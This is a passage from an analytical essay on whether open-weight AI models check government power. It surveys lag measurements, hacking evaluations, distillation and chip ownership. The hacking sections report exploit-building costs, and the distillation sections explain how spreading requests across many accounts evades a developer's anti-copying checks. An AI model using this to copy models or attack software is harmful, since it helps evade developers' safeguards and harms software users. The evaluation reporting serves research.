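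The best reply for those who hope diffusion will restrain the powerful is that some tasks have a ceiling, a point beyond which better performance has no practical use. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and doing it slightly better has little benefit. Once the leader is near the ceiling, the access effect lets others catch up. Many of the tasks that a government's critics need done may have such a ceiling. For example, a charity that translates prisoners' letters needs a good translation, and it does not matter if the interior ministry has a better translator.

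Ceilings matter much less in a direct contest. Pilz and colleagues list algorithmic trading, entertainment and law among the fields where a small advantage can bring a large reward, because the aim is to beat an opponent. The inclusion of law counts against premise 5, since suing the government is one of the main ways of restraining it. A ministry with a better model could write better briefs than the people suing it. It could then win close cases more often, though it might still lose when a judge thought the law was plainly against it. Hacking is also a contest. In such contests, widespread access to an older model may be a weak check on the few who have a newer one.

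### An illustration with lag and chips

A rough calculation illustrates how a modest delay and a difference in chips could combine, but it does not estimate any real government's advantage.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a leader uses the newest closed model and a follower uses an open one that trails it by *m* months. Suppose also that open models trail closed ones in cost by the same length of time as in capability. The follower then pays today what the leader paid *m* months ago, so the ratio of their costs is:

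13^(*m*/12)

A follower four months behind the leader pays about 2.4 times as much for the same work, and one seven months behind pays about 4.5 times as much. If the leader also has ten times as many chips, the two advantages multiply.

| Lag of the open model | Leader's output relative to the follower's, equal chips | The same, with ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 24 |
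| 7 months | 4.5 | 45 |
| 12 months | 13 | 130 |

The assumption about cost could be too high or too low. Many companies can serve the same open model and compete on price, which might make it cheaper than expected for its age. A follower with old or badly managed chips might pay more. The last column also treats the whole cost difference as extra work per chip. If part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips or thinner profit margins, the leader's advantage is smaller than the table shows.

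Even so, the arithmetic lets us compare the two gaps. At this rate, a tenfold difference in chips is equivalent to almost 11 months of lag. If a government had a thousand times as many chips as its critics, it could do a thousand times as much work with the best model in the world, even if the developer published that model the day it was finished. A short lag therefore proves rather little unless we also know how chips are actually distributed.

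The value of the extra work depends on the job. A security service that wants to read every citizen's messages benefits from every additional chip, while a reporter who wants to check one contract needs to do it only once. The table also leaves out tasks that the older model cannot do at all, because the follower's output on them is zero and the ratio is meaningless.

While costs fall at a steady rate, a constant lag gives the leader a constant proportional advantage. If costs start to fall faster, the same lag gives a bigger advantage. Forethought describes an extreme case in which better software alone produces three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI can do all of AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that this would happen once AI reaches that point. A four-month lead would then be like the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. On that view, open weights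 might restrain an executive for years and then stop doing so within a few months.

### Who can put a technology to use

Even a large lead in a technology gives little advantage to an organisation that cannot use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Rich states gain most from innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits. When an innovation is cheap but requires deep changes, the advantage can go to younger and more flexible organisations, including poor ones.

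Horowitz gives the example of suicide bombing. Although it costs very little, long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take it up, while newer groups did. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies went further in building a new kind of naval warfare around them. Horowitz expects an organisation to adapt more easily if it is young, spends money on experiments and defines its main task broadly.

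Open weights remove most of the cost of the model. The user still needs chips and has to decide which jobs to hand over, who will check the results and what to do with the staff. Governments usually have the money but are often bad at making these decisions. A campaign group of 30 people could plausibly get more from an open model in a month than a large ministry gets from a better one in two years. Horowitz's theory therefore gives premise 5 some support that the table above leaves out.

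It may not help the institutions that matter most, though. Courts, legislatures and many newspapers are old, have settled routines and spend little on experiments. An intelligence agency may be old too, but it can have a generous budget for new technology, so the most secretive part of the executive could adopt AI before the bodies that are supposed to supervise it. If AI agents become good enough to replace whole departments, as Forethought fears, a leader would not have to persuade reluctant officials to change how they work, which would make flexibility less important and money and chips more important.

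In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to a single weapon. He expects militaries to struggle to keep a lead in AI that grows out of commercial technology, since others can buy or copy it, and to keep a lead longer in AI with purely military uses. This is a fair argument against a lasting external monopoly, but it is less helpful to citizens, who can copy the commercial technology but have no use for missile defence software.

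### When danger strengthens the state

Diffusion might also give an executive more power than it had before. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His hypothetical example is a nuclear explosive that anyone could make at home from ordinary materials. Very few people would want to use it, but in a world of billions there would be enough of them to destroy civilisation.

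No present government could reliably stop all of them beforehand. Bostrom concludes that a society that had discovered such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing, and that some other dangers would need much stronger global government. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He presents this as what survival might require in such a world and does not propose it for the present one.

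Premise 1 strengthens his argument. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, a government can only watch the people who might use them, the chips the model would run on, or the laboratories where those people would do the harm. So the government's inability to recall the weights protects citizens, but it could also give the government its best excuse for surveillance.

Buterin replies that central authorities can also be a source of danger. He cites the possibility that government-funded gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities, caused the Covid pandemic. A system that records everyone all the time would also be very useful to a dictator who inherited it. Bostrom's argument supports surveillance only if a technology is that destructive and defences cannot keep up, and nobody has shown that today's open models meet those conditions. But an executive might not wait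 for proof. After one serious attack, a frightened public could grant emergency powers, even if better laboratory security would have worked as well.

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond raises the less apocalyptic worry that AI could give private people so many new abilities that existing institutions stop working. Laws often depend on some things being difficult, such as forging evidence, spying on a neighbour or filing thousands of complaints. If AI makes them easy, the state must either become much more capable or lose some of its functions to others. One of his small examples is ride-hailing, where an app largely took over from the city's taxi regulators and set its own rules about who could drive and at what price.

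Hammond's argument suggests that people can weaken a government without restraining it in the sense that premise 5 needs. A court overwhelmed by AI-written lawsuits loses power, which also weakens the citizen who needs that court to stop an unlawful order. If private platforms or gated communities take over from the government, people may end up with several rulers they cannot vote out instead of one ruler. The best reply is that institutions can use AI too. Courts could use it to sort the lawsuits, and legislatures could use it to read every page of the budget. Hammond would say that institutions have to adopt AI quickly, and Horowitz's work gives some reason to think they won't.

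*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes limiting diffusion directly, drawing on controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips, as they track fissile material, and prevent smuggling. Developers would protect their weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. It follows that nobody should publish the weights of a model that could help terrorists kill on a large scale.

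Their argument is stronger than Howard's on one point, because a government can try to track industrial chips in large data centres without inspecting anyone's laptop. Howard assumed that effective control would mean policing personal computers, since volunteers could pool their gaming machines to train a model. Limited control of the most dangerous models might also prevent the disaster that would lead people to accept Bostrom's freedom tags. So someone who wants a weak executive in 2040 could reasonably support a few export and security rules now.

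A government that registers every advanced chip might use the register for other purposes, since it shows an executive exactly whom to pressure. The encryption rules of the 1990s were meant for foreign armies and criminals but ended up covering a doctoral student's short program. A chip register under a court's control, with a narrow purpose and an expiry date, would be much safer than one in the president's office. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on other states to restrain a state that seeks AI dominance, expecting them to sabotage its projects. Such sabotage might stop a president from using AI to dominate China, but it would not protect Congress.

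### Openness with and without resources

Some critics of concentrated power doubt that publishing weights does much to reduce it. A 2024 paper in Nature, as summarised on Voss's personal blog, found that companies often use the language of openness in ways that concentrate power among a few large firms. After a release, the large firms still decide when the next model appears, and they own many of the machines people rent to run the current one.

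Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes a position between Howard's openness and a closed frontier. He accepts that the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons are serious and make central control look reasonable, but he objects to a few private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them, "not openness at all costs".

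A commons fits the theories better than publication alone, because it would give outsiders chips and skilled people as well as files. It would also be expensive. A ministry that funded it could threaten to withdraw the money, so a commons meant to restrain the executive would need several funders or a budget that the executive could not cut by itself.

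## Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

Premise 3, that released models are close enough to the frontier to matter, became much easier to believe in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Since then, several research groups and two governments have measured how far open models trail closed ones. Most of their estimates fall between three and eight months, depending heavily on which tests they used and how they counted the lag.

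### DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first major "reasoning" model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts 130 days between the first closed model to reach R1's score and R1 itself, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

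DeepSeek's R1 was about level with OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics, but it was much weaker at practical work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested the original R1 beside newer models. R1 scored 87.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, close to the 89.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5. But R1 fixed only 25.4% of a set of real software bugs and solved 16.7% of a set of hacking problems, while GPT-5 fixed 63% of the bugs and solved 73.5% of the hacking problems. GPT-5 came out almost seven months after R1, so these results exaggerate how far behind R1 was at its release, but they do show which skills DeepSeek had matched.

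The commercial analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. On their tests, R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

The price alarmed investors most. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $5.6 million for V3, the model from which it built R1. It calculated this by multiplying the chip-hours of V3's final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, salaries, the cost of buying chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. These omitted costs are large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

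Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. R1 suggested that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute could reproduce a new kind of model within months of seeing that it worked, when one could reasonably have expected the shortage to keep it years behind. Several Chinese companies then published weights of their own, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models.

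### How to calculate a lag

To calculate the lag on a given day, researchers take the score of the best open model available that day and look back to see when closed models reached it. If *O*(*d*) is the best open score on day *d*, and *C*(*t*) is the best closed score on day *t*, then:

lag(*d*) = *d* − min{*t* : *C*(*t*) ≥ *O*(*d*)}

The second term is the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high. Raschka uses this date. Epoch AI uses a later one, the most recent day when the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January, a new one scores 60 in April, and an open model scores 50 in June. The open model is five months behind counting from January, but only two months behind counting from April, when closed models moved past 50.

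Either way, the calculation measures how long ago closed models reached the open models' present abilities, so it can't be used to predict when open models will reach today's closed frontier. The lag grows by a day for every day without a new open release, then drops suddenly when one arrives.

### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

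The four-month figure relies on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model that is probably a little worse can pass. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

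The 8-point gap also looks like more than four months of progress. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete in half of its attempts. This task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When a closed model can do a ten-hour task, the best open one can do a task of just under six hours.

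Mozilla also finds that the open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but it would be unwise to rely on this projection. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in another index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe the result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind.

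Cloutier and colleagues also think that open models are catching up faster. They divide recent history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model of that era. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But this trend is based on only three points, and the last one depends on which closed model is chosen. Open developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. They took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is close to half as long, but six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

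### Public and private tests

A developer can train its model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or on the benchmark's own questions if they leak into its training data. The model's score then rises faster than its general ability. Private tests are less exposed to this problem because the developer has not seen the questions.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026, looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance, two of them private, and found the model about eight months behind closed models, roughly level with GPT-5.

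CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It assumes that every model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ and every task *j* has a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, giving equal weight to five subjects. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

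The gap varied widely between tests. DeepSeek V4 scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on the private test of translating programs between languages, and 46% to 79% on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles.

A broader 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern. It divided each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each step. Open models trailed by about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since, which conflicts with the trend Cloutier and colleagues found.

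Some of the difference between public and private test results may come from how the tests are run. Owners of private test questions often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to avoid sending the questions to the developer. These hosts sometimes set up a model badly, which lowers its score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, has started an index of how much accuracy open models keep on different companies' servers. CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 is less likely to be affected by this problem, because CAISI ran the model itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

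Public scores may be an even poorer guide to everyday use. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, which they attribute partly to the better software around it. According to the newsletter Interconnects, one leading index may misrepresent the frontier, and open models are likely to stay close mainly in coding, where public data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

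### Hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The other was a set of simulated company networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. GLM-5.2 got about as far on these as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse on the longer attacks than on the short problems. AISI gives the network results less weight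 because it has only a few networks.

These results may slightly understate what open models can do, because AISI did not tune its setup for each one, and someone who downloads a model can spend months doing so. A four-month lag in ability also does not imply the same lag in cost, since the open models were much cheaper than the older closed ones they matched. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

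In a separate assessment, CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than it did overall.

Z.ai made stronger claims for its next model, GLM-5.3, reporting a score of 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's independent measurement, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 first among open models in October 2026, but only level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

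An open model that trails closed ones by half a year can still be dangerous. Companies sometimes publish a security fix before their users have installed it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, records that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. An ordinary criminal or a small newspaper could afford that. A government that wants to be the only one able to do such things would keep that exclusivity only for about as long as open models lag.

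### The assessment of Kimi K3

A general score can hide how far an open model trails closed ones in a particular skill, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot AI released K3 in July 2026, causing a political argument in Washington. By Raschka's count, it was 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out. On 1 September, Mozilla found the best open model only three points behind the closed leader on a widely used general index. But when the British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking ability, they found a much larger gap.

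One of their tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into an attack. Partial results, such as crashing the program or reading off-limits memory, also count. The most serious result is "arbitrary code execution", in which the attacker can make the target run any instructions.

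The other test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. They estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines their results with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
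| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws (of 41) that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately included a way to complete the attack.

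K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. At a 10% rate, an attacker who tried seven times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. That would matter less to an attacker with many poorly protected targets than to one who needed to break into a particular ministry.

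The assessment was preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off. Those safeguards block many hacking requests from ordinary customers, whereas K3's did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These customers would therefore have found a smaller difference between the models than the table shows, but a government that could obtain the American models without safeguards would have had the full advantage.

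Closed models then moved further ahead. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its usual safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four months. He thought the gap had shrunk in months, but that more progress now happens in each month.

### After the November releases

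Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, shortly after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Raschka compared the leading models on 3 December, using an Artificial Analysis index that keeps a common scale over time. Fable 5.2 led with 368. K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and the other 29 days passed between then and the comparison.

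The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind closed models. By this measure, the world's best open models would be about three months further behind without Chinese releases, so premise 3 depends partly on premise 2.

Three months probably understates the lag on unfamiliar work, for the same reason that DeepSeek V4 looked better on the tests its developer chose than on CAISI's. No government has published a comparable assessment of K3.1 Pro using private tests.

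### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates start from the day a developer released a closed model to the public, but the developer's staff may already have had the model for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, it waited about 114 days before releasing Fable 5.

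An executive could get access during that time, by agreement or by order. If a 114-day delay were typical, a government with early access would have been about 207 days (almost seven months) ahead of the best open model on 3 December, compared with three months by Raschka's count. Epoch AI also warns that closed laboratories sometimes never release their most capable models, and outsiders cannot measure that part of the lag.

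### How distillation works

Open developers have caught up quickly partly because they can learn from the closed models themselves. To distil a hosted model, a developer sends it a large number of questions and saves the answers, including any working that it shows. The developer then trains its own model, the "student", to predict those answers one piece of text at a time. In symbols, if *x* is a question and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the pieces of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

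−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student gives each piece, so the sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. In the original form of distillation, the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to the words it did not choose. A customer of a hosted model usually gets only the text, without these probabilities.

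Training a student model on another model's answers can save a great deal of compute, because the student learns from finished solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller open models, and Epoch AI compares their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Weights in use at each step | MATH | GPQA |
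|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but very little of its skill on the four-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%. Distillation therefore seems to pass on problem-solving methods better than broad knowledge, which takes up more room in a model.

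Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, doesn't need much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

### The allegations and the evidence

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Fable's outputs to train Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, K3's test results support the charge. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn a lot about programming and little about building attacks, which fits K3's scores.

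This is suggestive, but an ordinary delay would also explain it. Closed models made a large jump in hacking in April 2026, only three months before Moonshot released K3. Any laboratory four to six months behind would have missed that jump, whether or not it copied anyone. GLM-5.2 is also evidence against applying The Decoder's explanation to Chinese models generally, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its job. Z.ai's researchers have worked on the same line of models since 2021.

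R1 is the best evidence that a laboratory can replicate a breakthrough without copying the original model's outputs. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from its customers, so DeepSeek had little of that reasoning to copy. By DeepSeek's account, R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek's base model may have learned from text that OpenAI's models wrote, since a lot of it was on the web by then. But the most important step came from knowing that reasoning models were possible and working out how to train one.

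Laboratories also learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs, and from each other's open models. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, using limited public information.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation could make up for a good part of their disadvantage, but not all of it. The evidence for the estimate is limited. One of Epoch's examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of several methods its developers used.

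### What closing access would do

A closed developer can make distillation harder by hiding its models' reasoning, checking customers' identities, limiting how much each customer uses, and looking for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions. These measures would stop careless copying, but a determined laboratory could spread its requests across many accounts. Four billion tokens divided among 10,000 accounts is 400,000 each, less than a sixth of what AISI allowed a model for a single attempt at one hacking problem.

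The surest defence is to stop selling the best models to the public and offer them only to selected customers. A rough calculation suggests how much this might lengthen the lag. Suppose that without distillation an open developer needed three times as much compute to reach the same level. Suppose also that its effective compute, counting both new chips and better methods, grew tenfold a year. The extra delay would be:

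12 × log 3 / log 10 ≈ 5.7 months

If it needed only twice as much compute, the delay would be about 3.6 months. Both the savings and the growth rate are assumptions. If they hold, open developers could trail by eight to ten months instead of four, but they would still be competing.

The delay would probably take a while to appear. Developers already hold large collections of answers from closed models, and they can keep distilling whichever open model is strongest. Over time those answers would become outdated, and developers would have to rely more on reinforcement learning, which requires chips that many Chinese laboratories find hard to get.

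Closing access would take the best hosted models away from the public and slow the development of open alternatives. Companies might resist because they would lose most of their customers. A government that ordered the closure would benefit in two ways, because its critics would have to rely on open models and those models would fall further behind its own.

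## Measurements of who can run and use released models

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Anyone with a large enough disk could download them, but far fewer people could run them. Premise 4 is that people who download released models can run them at a useful scale. K3 is a hard test of this premise because it is one of the largest open-weight models.

### The memory a large model needs

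A model runs quickly only if all its weights fit in the fast memory attached to AI chips. For *N* weights stored at *b* bits each, the memory in bytes is:

*M* = *N* × *b* / 8

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. A top-end chip such as Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone takes at least five chips.

The real files are a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to the cloud vendor Yotta Labs (2026), which needs six chips. The extra space probably holds parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision and scaling factors that the four-bit format requires.

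K3 also needs working memory to store intermediate results as it processes text, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. These results take up more memory with longer texts and more users. Yotta Labs puts the total memory needed at roughly two terabytes or more. Seven B300s would barely hold two terabytes, but servers usually come with eight, which hold 2.3 terabytes.

K3 uses only a small part of this memory at any moment. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the model has 896 specialised "experts", of which 16 process each piece of text, along with two that are always active. K3 therefore calculates with about 104 billion of its weights at a time, less than 4% of the total, but the rest must stay in memory in case they are needed for the next word. This suits a company that serves hundreds of people from one set of chips, but it is wasteful for one person, who has to pay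 for the whole 1.56 terabytes to ask a single question.

Data centre costs give a rough idea of the price of eight Nvidia B300 chips. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak calculating speed with that of Nvidia's older H100. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power equipment. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so eight would cost around $1 million. The true figure could be quite different, because New Carlisle runs largely on Amazon's own chips and a small buyer of Nvidia chips would not get Amazon's prices.

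Older chips such as the H100 can load K3, but they run it more slowly because they have to convert its four-bit weights as they go, according to Thunder Compute, another cloud vendor. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to hold the files. Thunder Compute concludes that most teams can use K3 only as a hosted service. Companies that rent out chips benefit from this conclusion, but the memory figures support it.

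### What fits on a laptop

A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which a good laptop can hold. One with seven billion takes up 3.5 and runs on almost any recent machine.

How far laptop models trail larger ones depends on the task. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in January 2025 were close to it in mathematics but well behind in science. Small models have improved since then, but so have large ones. The largest open models trail closed ones by several months, so a laptop model must trail closed models by more than that on most tasks, and by much more on tasks that need broad knowledge or many hours of independent work.

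A model that runs on a laptop is good enough for some people. A lawyer can use one to search a client's papers without showing them to anyone. But if she used the same laptop to look for security flaws in a ministry's software, she would have little hope of beating a team that has K3, let alone one with a closed model.

### One agent and ten thousand

People who can run a model may still be unable to run enough copies of it. An agent is a model working on a task by itself, with tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. A thousand agents can try different approaches to a problem at the same time and share whatever looks promising, while a single agent has to work through the problem step by step.

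In September 2026 OpenAI used this method to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how separate groups of agents tried to prove and to disprove that the flow always stays smooth. About 100 agents first settled a related question, the Euler problem, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and repeatedly shared each group's best ideas with the others. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

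If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century. Even a perfect copy of OpenAI's model would have been of little use on this problem to someone who could run only one agent.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

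A small organisation with one machine containing eight B300s would need about ten months to do the same volume of work, 130 billion tokens. This assumes that the machine could generate 5,000 tokens a second with K3 across all its agents, though the real speed would vary with the software and the length of the text. To finish in 88 hours, the organisation would need 82 such machines, which would cost about $82 million to buy.

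K3 probably would not have found the proof anyway, because OpenAI used an unreleased model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra. But plenty of easier work can also be divided well among agents, such as checking every program a government uses for flaws.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, equal to some five million H100s, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The five American companies' share was 63% in early 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated while open models have spread.

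The best-known AI developers rent most of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and they owned very little of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply, leaving the rest for other users, including companies that serve open models.

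The share of computing capacity available to users of open models may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic have been renting capacity faster than the industry adds it, which probably helped push up the hourly price of chips by about 30% in early 2026. In Epoch's deliberately simple projection, the two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity, grow a third faster than the total each year, and hold about 80% within five years. Users of open models would then have to compete for the rest at market prices.

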